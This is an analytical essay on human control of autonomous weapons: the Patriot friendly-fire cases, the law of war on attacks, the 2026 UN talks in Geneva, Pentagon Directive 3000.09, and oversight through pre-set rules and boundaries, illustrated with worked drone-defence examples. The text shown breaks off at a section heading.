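### The cost of holding fire

After the F-18 accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how many people would have died because of the new rule.

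Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated defence against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles. Such an attack could overwhelm people who approve every shot, as well as supervisors who distrust the system and keep interfering. He objects to using a mode designed for such attacks in a different situation without asking what has changed.

How sure a crew should be before firing depends on how many people each kind of mistake would kill. Let H be the expected deaths if the crew holds fire on a hostile target, and F the expected deaths if it fires on a friendly one. If the shot is certain to hit, firing costs fewer lives on average when the chance that the target is friendly is below H/(H + F). Suppose a missile would kill 20 people and a friendly jet has a crew of two. The threshold is 20/22, or about 91%, so the crew should fire even if it has serious doubts. If the threat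 is instead a small drone that kills an average of one person per ten attacks, the threshold falls to 0.1/2.1, or about 5%.

Few commanders would want to fire at something that was 90% likely to be friendly, and the calculation leaves out a lot, including the chance that the track is nothing at all. But the calculation does weaken the argument that defence against drones is safe to automate because drones carry nobody. A single small drone usually threatens fewer people than a ballistic missile, so where crewed aircraft share the airspace, the defender must be much surer of a target's identity before firing at a suspected drone than at a suspected missile.

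The case for automatic fire is strongest where the threat is fast and deadly, or where commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of the area. In 2003, Patriot crews faced such a threat, but they also had friendly jets overhead. Semi-automatic mode might have saved the F-18, but only if the operators had used the extra step to question the track instead of accepting its label.

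## What the law requires a person to decide

The law of war requires people to make certain judgments about each attack, but no treaty requires a person to approve each shot. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most important requirements for those judgments. Its rules on attacks protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. They weren't written to protect friendly jets, so the Patriot accidents fell mainly under the Army's own rules. The United States and Türkiye aren't parties to the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, treats the main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

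### Three rules and 20 drones

Suppose a commander has 20 drones that recognize howitzers and attack them without human approval. Scouts counted 20 enemy howitzers this morning on farmland around a village, and the commander wants to send the drones over that farmland.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives. Article 48 is the "basic rule" of distinction, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A howitzer nearly always qualifies. A farm truck may qualify while it carries shells to the guns, but not once it returns to farm work. People's status can change even faster. Article 51(3) protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the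 fighting, and Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that the user can't direct at a specific military objective. If the drones can't tell a howitzer from a combine harvester, launching them over farmland at harvest time is illegal even if they happen to hit only howitzers.

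Proportionality, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The law has no formula for weighing the two. The test depends on what the commander could foresee, so a reckless attack is not excused because it happened to harm few civilians.

Article 57 requires the commander to take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the targets and choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Article 57(2)(b) also requires the commander to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is the hardest to reconcile with a swarm that operates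 alone, because a commander can't cancel an attack by a drone that is out of contact.

### One attack or 20

All these rules apply to an "attack", which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting at an incoming drone is therefore an attack. But the definition doesn't settle where one attack ends and the next begins.

The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarizes the researcher Kwik's four ways to count attacks. An attack could be each shot, all shots at the same target, a burst at a small group, or every shot at targets that share some characteristic. In Kwik's example, the same firing counts as 13 attacks by the first method and eight by the second. By the fourth, the 20 drones could be carrying out one attack on "howitzers".

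Whether a strike is lawful can depend on whether it counts as one attack or several. Suppose 19 of the 20 howitzers stand in open fields and one stands beside an apartment building, where a strike would probably kill six civilians. If the strike is a single attack, the commander weighs six deaths against 20 guns. If each howitzer is a separate attack, the 19 in open fields raise no difficulty, but for the last the commander weighs six deaths against one gun. A conscientious commander could approve the single attack on all 20 but refuse a separate attack on the one beside the building.

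Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that the military advantage should be assessed for the attack "as a whole", and the U.S. military's law-of-war manual states a similar position. The ICRC accepts this only if the attack is a finite event and the strikes belong together. Strikes on several radars can be assessed together if the aim is to disable the air-defence system they serve, but strikes on twenty unconnected guns probably can't.

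Two rules limit how much even the broad view helps the commander. Article 51(5)(a) forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. Article 57 would still require the commander, if feasible, to spare the gun beside the apartments or attack it in some other way.

According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. Launching the drones against 20 howitzers would therefore start 20 attacks at once. The commander could approve them all with one decision to launch, but that decision would have to be lawful for everything that any of the drones might strike. So even the ICRC, which wants strict new limits, doesn't read existing law as requiring a person to approve each engagement separately.

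It gives two reasons for treating activation as the start of the attack. The first is that the law requires human assessments, and the weapon operates without any after activation. The second is that several rules on landmines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The first reason is somewhat circular, because it dates the attack from the last time a person could assess it. But if the attack began only when a drone's camera detected a target, there might be nobody making the required judgments.

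### How long a judgment lasts

The Protocol sets no maximum duration or area for an attack. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. The commander must therefore make a new judgment once the facts behind the old one may no longer hold.

In the farmland example, suppose a vehicle the drones would mistake for a howitzer enters the area about once every ten hours, at random. The chance that at least one arrives is 2.5% during a 15-minute mission, 18% during two hours and 91% during a day. If the area is four times as large and the traffic equally dense, the two-hour chance rises to 55%. A time limit therefore does little to contain the risk unless the commander also limits the area. A judgment might stay valid for a day on the open sea, far from shipping lanes, but in a town 15 minutes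 could be too long.

The judgment's validity also depends on how precisely people have chosen the targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that selecting a target is a process of narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, rather than a single act of choice. It is then useful to ask at which stage people stop narrowing the pool and software takes over.

According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons drew a similar line between a "specific group of targets" that the people behind the attack have picked, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection. "Those 20 howitzers" would be a specific group, and "any howitzer in this area" would be a class. The drones in the reported attacks near Chasiv Yar and in Zaporizhzhia were selecting from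 a class. A swarm that can only share out targets that people have already picked would be attacking a specific group, even though nobody decides which drone hits which gun.

The chair added that a system's capabilities are what matter. A swarm that could choose its own targets would therefore still count as an autonomous weapon when its commander gave it a fixed list of targets.

### How much control is enough

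The ICRC and the states that want a binding treaty start from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The user therefore has to judge every possible strike in advance, which is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC wants those limits in a treaty because states disagree about what existing law already demands.

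The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons would have to recognize surrender. States don't agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. This is the ICRC's most persuasive argument, because a soldier who surrenders can become protected from attack within seconds, which isn't true of equipment such as a howitzer.

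The ICRC is less convincing on swarms. It warns that commanders may be able to predict the behavior of complex swarms only as probabilities, and concludes that such systems, if based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But artillery officers also work with probabilities, and uncertainty about which drone will strike a verified target matters much less than uncertainty about what the swarm will strike. When a swarm divides its tasks by auction, for example, people can still control what is on the task list even if they can't predict which drone will win each task.

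Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes leads the disarmament group Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons. According to Burak Oktenli's account for the Lieber Institute, Moyes argues that human decision-making stops being meaningful if people don't know how an autonomous decision came about, where its information came from or how current it was. An operator who approves a symbol marked "hostile" fails this test despite being formally in the loop. A commander who launches drones at warships based on a recent, verified report might pass it. Critics can fairly object that "meaningful" has no measurable threshold, but neither does "excessive" in the proportionality rule, which commanders have to apply anyway.

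The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgment, the term in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The term's flexibility is useful because a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water needs less supervision than a drone over a town. Like Russia, the United States opposes a new binding treaty and considers existing law sufficient. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that software could one day do it as well or better.

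The ICRC replies that parts of Article 57 apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that those are people. Both sides have a point. Software may well become better than a tired lieutenant at telling artillery from farm machinery, but somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough to use in a particular village on a particular day. Each state decides for itself what "appropriate" requires, which makes a breach almost impossible to prove.

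Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), abandons individual approval as the main safeguard. Carey thinks responsibility should attach to judgments that commanders actually make, such as choosing a weapon's program and marking where it may act alone. The ICRC also places the decisive judgment before the weapon acts. Unlike Carey, however, it holds that advance instructions can't satisfy the duty of precaution on their own, since commanders must also cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Carey expects jamming to cut the link to the weapon in the places where autonomy is most useful, so cancelling often wouldn't be feasible.

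The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't itself excuse the user from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a drone is too fast or too isolated for anyone to stop it, the law may require the commander to use a slower or better-connected weapon that could do the same job. This matters most for attackers, who can often wait, while a base facing 40 drones that are 50 seconds away may have no slower option.

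### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), which it discussed in March 2026, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combined terms used by each camp. The text would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It also listed measures that states "should" take, including limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a system may carry out on its own.

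A new draft followed in July. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it did not ban targeting people with autonomous weapons and no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger, and listed paragraph 36, on the human role, among the key elements to keep.

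American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on the last day of talks, according to a Washington Post report relayed by China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. They reportedly removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The last requirement sounds like human approval of each attack, but it may have required less, since Xinhua doesn't quote the deleted wording and the December text contained nothing that strict.

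Austria partly confirmed this account the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. It complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

Paragraph 36 remained, with a small change. The July draft required human judgment and control, while the new version read "control and human judgment", which could mean that only the judgment has to be human. Greece preferred the old order, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its reading, such phrases do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct human control. A government could therefore accept the paragraph and still launch a swarm that nobody supervises in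 flight.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It recommended that the review conference endorse the agreed elements and decide what the group should do next. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text weaker than the progress that led to it, but good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing.

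The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that an earlier version said "negotiate" instead of "elaborate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were removed during the final night. Løvold blames Russia and the United States, although the objections he describes from that night were Russia's.

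The instrument could still become binding, but any party can prevent that. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. The CCW tightened its restrictions on mines in 1996, but most states considered them too weak and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. For now, the rules that bind a commander using a swarm are the general ones on attacks.

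### Who answers for a mistake

Those general rules depend on somebody being answerable for an attack. In a 2022 study that Oktenli summarizes, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, gave four reasons why it is difficult to hold someone responsible for attacks by autonomous weapons. States haven't settled how the law applies to these weapons. Unpredictable software worsens existing disputes about who is to blame when something goes wrong. Responsibility is divided among so many people, from programmers to commanders, that no one person can be held to account. And when commanders commit to using a system, they may be unable to foresee what it will do.

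Commanders are already responsible for attacks with weapons whose exact effects they can't foresee. An artillery officer, for example, doesn't know exactly where each shell will land. Legality depends on whether the officer's expectations were reasonable and whether the attack was lawful given those expectations. The same tests work for a swarm. A tragedy can also already leave nobody guilty of a crime, because criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended. An honest mistake may therefore not be a war crime, whether a gunner or a program made it. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts in either case.

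This reply deals well with the claim that responsibility disappears altogether, but its comparison with artillery is flawed. Shells scatter around a point that somebody chose, and one stray shell doesn't make the next more likely to stray, whereas a software error can repeat across many drones. If each of 20 drones has an independent 1% chance of striking the wrong thing, the chance of five or more wrong strikes is about one in 700,000. If all 20 run the same software and share a flaw, there could be a 1% chance that they all strike the wrong thing together. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.2 in both cases, so a commander who knows only the average can't tell a small risk of one wrong strike from a small risk of 20.

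The commander can learn the difference only if somebody has tested the whole swarm in similar conditions. Boulanin's worry about the number of people involved is most serious here, because the programmer may never have seen the village and the commander may never have seen the test results. Oktenli regards three of the four problems as matters of governance and only the last, foreseeability, as partly one of engineering. Even there, better engineering won't help if nobody has the duty to pass on what the tests found.

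Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is true of blame for a particular strike, if control can include the decision to launch. A commander who knew that the drones mistake harvesters for howitzers and launched them at harvest time is responsible for the result, even if nobody could have stopped them in flight.

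### What a substitute has to preserve

A commander who gives up individual approval still has to make the judgments that were supposed to be part of it. Before the 20 drones leave, someone with authority over the launch must be able to explain why anything they might strike would be a lawful target, and why the expected harm around each target wouldn't be excessive. The explanation must cover the exceptions, even if most of the targets will be howitzers in empty fields. It must also be based on tests of what the drones mistake for howitzers, because otherwise it would be a guess.

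The commander also has to decide in advance when the judgment expires and what the drones do then, because a drone out of contact can't receive a new one. While there is a link, somebody has to follow events closely enough to notice if the attack becomes unlawful, and be able to stop it. Article 57(2)(b) applies for as long as stopping the attack is feasible.

An investigator must later be able to find out who made the judgment and what that person knew at the time. That person must also have been free to refuse. If the commander had no authority to keep the drones on the ground, or no information that could have justified doing so, the launch order has the same defect as a tired analyst's automatic approval.

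## Oversight by policy: rules set before the engagement

A commander who can't approve each shot can write a rule beforehand that software applies to every object it detects. The rule has to specify the class of target, the conditions for firing, the permitted weapon, the mode, and who may change any of these. Navies have long used such rules because a sea-skimming missile can leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond.

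### Doctrine on an Aegis warship

Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles on many American warships. Michael Carey explains in an article for the Lieber Institute that the captain selects among "doctrines", which combine levels of autonomy for different expected threats. The system then acts within that selection, and the captain doesn't approve every intercept.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the settings in *Army of None* (2018). Each doctrine statement pairs a kind of threat with a response. In the modes called Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, a person must act before a missile launches, and the modes differ in how much of the preparation the computers do. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at anything that fits an active statement, unless someone stops it. A captain could therefore require approval for shots at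 aircraft while letting the ship fire by itself at fast missiles coming in low over open water. The crew also has a key-operated switch that blocks every launch, whatever the doctrine. The Patriot crews of 2003 could not ready a launcher without also letting it fire, because one order did both.

One of the worst mistakes people have made while approving a shot themselves also involved an Aegis ship. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain authorized the shot. A rule set in advance would have spared the airliner if it allowed fire only at descending aircraft, but not if it allowed fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored radio warnings.

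Carey doubts that the Aegis approach would work for attacking swarms. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew, so it can wait for its captain to choose a program. An attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in one flight. A single rule strict enough for the village would lose most of the benefit of autonomy in the empty territory, and changing the rule mid-flight requires a communications link that jamming may have cut. Defending a base is much closer to the Aegis case.

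### A rule for the 40 drones

For the base with 40 drones approaching, the commander could write this rule:

> When this rule is on, launch an interceptor at any object that the radar classifies as a small drone, if it is flying towards the base below 300 metres at 20 to 60 metres per second and does not answer a request to identify itself. Do not launch if a known friendly aircraft is within 500 metres of it. Show any other approaching object to the operator and hold fire until the operator decides. The operator may stop any shot or switch the rule off. Only the base commander may change the rule or switch it on.

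This puts the operator on the loop for small drones that meet every condition and in the loop for everything else.

A hostile drone at 30 metres per second meets every condition. The system takes 20 seconds to identify it and then launches an interceptor, which arrives 30 seconds later, when the drone is still 1.5 kilometres away. That leaves time for a second interceptor if the first misses. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, a second try cuts the expected number of drones that get through from 12 to fewer than four.

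Launching at once, however, leaves the operator only the interceptors' 30 seconds of flight to call off a mistaken shot, enough to check three tracks. Waiting until the last moment would give the operator 50 seconds, enough to check five, but leave no time for a second shot. The commander has to choose between these when writing the rule, and the choice depends on how likely it is that something friendly is among the 40.

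Suppose that one of the 40 is a friendly drone on its way home whose transponder, the radio that answers identification requests, has failed. It also meets every condition, so the system launches an interceptor at it. The operator is allowed to stop the shot, but nothing distinguishes this track from the other 39. The commander has in effect decided to treat a drone that doesn't answer as hostile.

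That assumption is reasonable if the commander switches the rule on when a mass attack begins, but reckless if the rule stays on all week. Suppose friendly drones return 20 times a day, a transponder fails on one flight in 100, and a single hostile drone approaches about once every ten days. In a typical ten days, two silent friendly drones and one hostile drone fly towards the base, so a silent object is more likely to be friendly. During a 100-second mass attack, the chance that a silent friendly drone also turns up is only about one in 4,300, though it would be higher if the attack sent friendly drones hurrying home.

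The commander could also tell friendly drones with failed transponders to return above 300 metres. Such a drone wouldn't meet the conditions, so the system would show it to the operator and hold fire. An attacker who learned of this could fly there too, but the operator would still decide whether to fire. But five drones at that height would use up all of the operator's 50 seconds.

A medical helicopter is an easier case if the radar classifies it correctly. It isn't a small drone, so the system shows it to the operator, who has one unusual object to judge instead of 40 similar ones. That is a good use of the operator's time. But the helicopter's safety depends on its transponder and the radar's label, since the software can't detect the red cross on its side. If the transponder fails and the radar misclassifies the helicopter as a small drone when it slows to land, the system will fire at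 it.

### Weights instead of rules

A rule of this kind either permits an action or forbids it. David Omand, a former director of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed a more flexible system. In Carey's summary, commanders would assign weights to the considerations on a law-of-war checklist, and the machine would look for the action with the best overall score. It would also keep a log, so that "the commander who set the weights" could be held accountable.

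Suppose a commander values the destruction of an ammunition store at 60 points and subtracts 10 points for each expected civilian death. The machine would attack if it expected four deaths, since the score would be 20, but hold fire if it expected seven, since the score would be −10. An investigator could see that this commander was prepared to accept up to six expected deaths to destroy the store, a limit that most commanders never put in writing. The machine would also treat identical cases the same way, however tired its operators were.

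Replacing a prohibition with a weight can allow attacks that the prohibition would rule out. If attacking a working hospital subtracts 100 points, a target inside it worth 120 points still scores 20, and the machine attacks. The rule of distinction has no exception for large gains. Designers would have to apply the absolute prohibitions first and use weights only for the choices that remain.

Proportionality involves weighing, but the scores depend on estimates, and a machine that picks the attack with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. If 40 possible attacks are equally bad and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations better than it is. A human planner who compares 40 estimates has the same problem, but may ask why one of the attacks looks so good.

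The weights also cover only what somebody thought to put on the checklist. If a bridge is the only way out for refugees and the checklist counts only deaths in the blast, the bridge gets the same score as any other. A commander who chooses 10 points instead of 12 probably doesn't know which attacks that will change. For accountability to be more than a signature, the commander should see the decisions the weights produce in a set of realistic cases, including some the commander would refuse, before approving the weights.

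### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the latest public version of the Pentagon's rules for building and using such systems. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

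Software that picks targets and passes them to a separate weapon fits poorly into these categories. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and CSIS argues that targeting software should itself count as one. Otherwise the software could do most of the selecting while the attacking drone remained officially semi-autonomous.

The directive requires weapons to be designed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean judgment about when to switch a system on. It does not require a human in the loop. A Defense Department official got this wrong in June 2026, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 version had no such rule either, and the phrase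 "in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that a weapon which can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area stops or asks an operator for input. In the second review, they also check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough.

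Four kinds of system are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by engaging objects in time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects
- autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

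The rule for the 40 drones falls under the exemption from senior review for defending bases. A swarm that hunted for any howitzer in an area would need that review, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. The exemption suits defenders, who have little time, but it also exempts the systems that people are least able to supervise. An operator who can check three tracks out of 40 still counts as supervising all of them. Testing, legal review and the requirement for appropriate judgment still apply, because the exemption covers only the senior review.

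It is unclear how strict the review is in practice. Lawfare quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and found no evidence that this had changed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision described by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, calls for the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration.

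Policy, rather than engineering, can also determine a drone's mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although procedure requires an operator to make the final decision to engage. A commander could change that procedure much faster than an engineer could redesign the drone. A drone meant to use its autonomous mode would then formally need the senior review, but in practice this safeguard depends on somebody recognizing that a change of settings has created a different kind of weapon.

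### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. By early December, neither a new text nor an announcement that the Pentagon had missed the deadline had appeared in public. It is therefore unclear outside the government whether the directive has been updated and, if so, what changed.

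The memorandum describes only roughly what an update should contain. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a wider policy of removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment. That policy also requires systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor what they do and correct it as needed. None of this requires a person to approve each engagement or forbids the Pentagon to require that.

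Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops, and wanted an answer by 26 June, according to his office. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to put the human role into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't define those levels any more clearly than the directive does.

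It is also disputed whether the Pentagon had already dropped the requirement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that a January memo on AI "apparently removed" it. That account seems incomplete, since in June the president ordered an update to the directive and the Pentagon was still citing it. But officials could pay less attention to the requirement even while it remains in force.

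### How rules fail

The simplest failure occurs in a case that nobody foresaw. Testing every combination of a rule's conditions won't reveal a condition that somebody forgot. The rule for the 40 drones has no condition for what lies underneath, so an interceptor could bring a drone down on a crowded road. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly learned to recognize fuel tanks, but recognizing a tank doesn't show who is standing nearby. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. Requiring the software to hold fire and ask a person about unusual cases helps only if the software can recognize them.

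Sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose the commander adds a rule that a gun must fire at any drone within 600 metres of the barracks. A hostile drone then enters that zone while it is 400 metres from the medical helicopter. If the ban on firing near friendly aircraft also applies to the gun, the system has orders both to fire and to hold fire. Either action could kill people, and the software will follow whichever rule its designers ranked higher, though they may not have considered helicopters. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as rules are added. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

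Rules go out of date too, sometimes within minutes. In a scenario published by Just Security, a commander sends a swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the aircraft saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles. Without any change to the order, an attack on a specific group has become a search for a type of target.

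An enemy can also make a rule obsolete on purpose. If attackers find out that the base's system fires by itself only at drones flying faster than 20 metres per second, they can fly theirs at 19. In the version above, the system refers those drones to the operator, so flying all 40 at that speed would bring back the queue the rule was supposed to remove.

Policies last longer than battlefield rules, but they also become outdated. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated six months after someone writes it. Keeping policies current requires people to watch how the systems behave, and the Pentagon seems to have too few people doing this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems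 after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for such guidance had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that its working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

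Failures that arise only when many units interact are the hardest to foresee. Suppose a second launch site a few kilometres away follows the same rule. Its interceptors are small, fly low, have no transponders and chase drones towards the base. They look like attackers on the base's radar, so the base launches interceptors at them, and the second site may respond in the same way. If each interceptor triggers another 0.5 launches on average, 40 initial launches lead to 80 in total. If each triggers 0.9, the total is 400. At one or more, the launches continue until somebody intervenes or the interceptors run out.

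Both sites would be following the rule exactly, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem. Directive 3000.09 rightly requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but this is difficult because the behaviour may depend on how many units take part and where they are. This case is simple to fix, since the interceptors could carry transponders or each site could tell the other what it has launched. But somebody has to foresee the problem or discover it in a test with both sites.

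### Who can correct a bad rule, and how fast

People get several chances to catch an error under the rule for the 40 drones, and they know different things each time.

| Human decision | When | Information available | Errors it can catch | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and approving the rule | Days to months before | Test results, expected threats, the law | Wrong target class, missing conditions, conflicting rules | Days or longer, with retesting |
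| Switching it on | Minutes to hours before | Warning of an attack, friendly flight plans | A sound rule in the wrong situation | Seconds, by leaving it off |
| Stopping a shot | During the attack | Tracks and labels on a screen | A few visibly odd tracks | Seconds, if the interceptor can still turn away |

The decision to switch the rule on is probably the most valuable of these decisions. The commander knows things that the rule's writers couldn't know, such as which friendly drones are in the air, and still has more than ten seconds to think. If the commander leaves the rule on permanently because attacks may come at any hour, no one makes that decision before an attack, and oversight depends on people who wrote the rule months ago and an operator who can check three tracks.

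A bad rule also does more damage than a bad operator before anyone corrects it, because the software repeats the mistake at every base that uses the rule, while an operator who misjudges one track may get the next one right. But correcting the rule can fix the problem at all those bases at once, which is much faster than retraining every operator.

The directive requires that programmers be able to correct a weapon's behaviour quickly, but changes to a fielded system also need suitable tests, and a substantially different algorithm or set of targets can require a new senior review. The base's defences are exempt from that review, so its commander could remove a dangerous condition overnight, but could also widen the target class just as quickly after a bad night, when the pressure to do so would be greatest.

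## Oversight by boundary: limits of place, time and number

The rule for the 40 drones protects a medical helicopter only if the radar labels the helicopter correctly. A boundary is a limit that holds even when the software is wrong about everything inside it. For example, the base commander could keep interceptors within two kilometres of the base, allow ten launches per order, and have the permission to fire expire after five minutes. The system might still shoot down a helicopter that came close, but it couldn't hit one landing at a town five kilometres away, whatever label the radar gave it. The distance limit wouldn't weaken the defence against this attack, because the interceptors meet the drones within 1.5 kilometres of the base.

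Unless something independent enforces it, a boundary depends on the same software or people whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. At about 2:30 a.m. on 27 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American cavalry regiment crossed into another American unit's sector. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) recounts that the regiment had orders not to fire beyond that boundary and not to fire unless fired upon, but its commanders hadn't established where they were. Nothing else prevented the regiment from firing on the wrong side of the boundary, and its troops shot at five American engineers who were waiting with a broken-down ammunition carrier, killing one and wounding another.

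Some limits are much easier to enforce independently than others. A device can enforce a limit on number just by counting, and loading only ten interceptors into the launcher does so without a device. A time limit needs a clock that the enemy can't alter, and a limit of place needs an accurate position. A limit on target type usually needs software that recognizes targets, and so relies on the judgment the boundary was meant to avoid. Hardware can sometimes help, since a missile that homes in only on radar signals can't home in on a person, though it could still hit a civilian radar.

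### Carey's map of permissions

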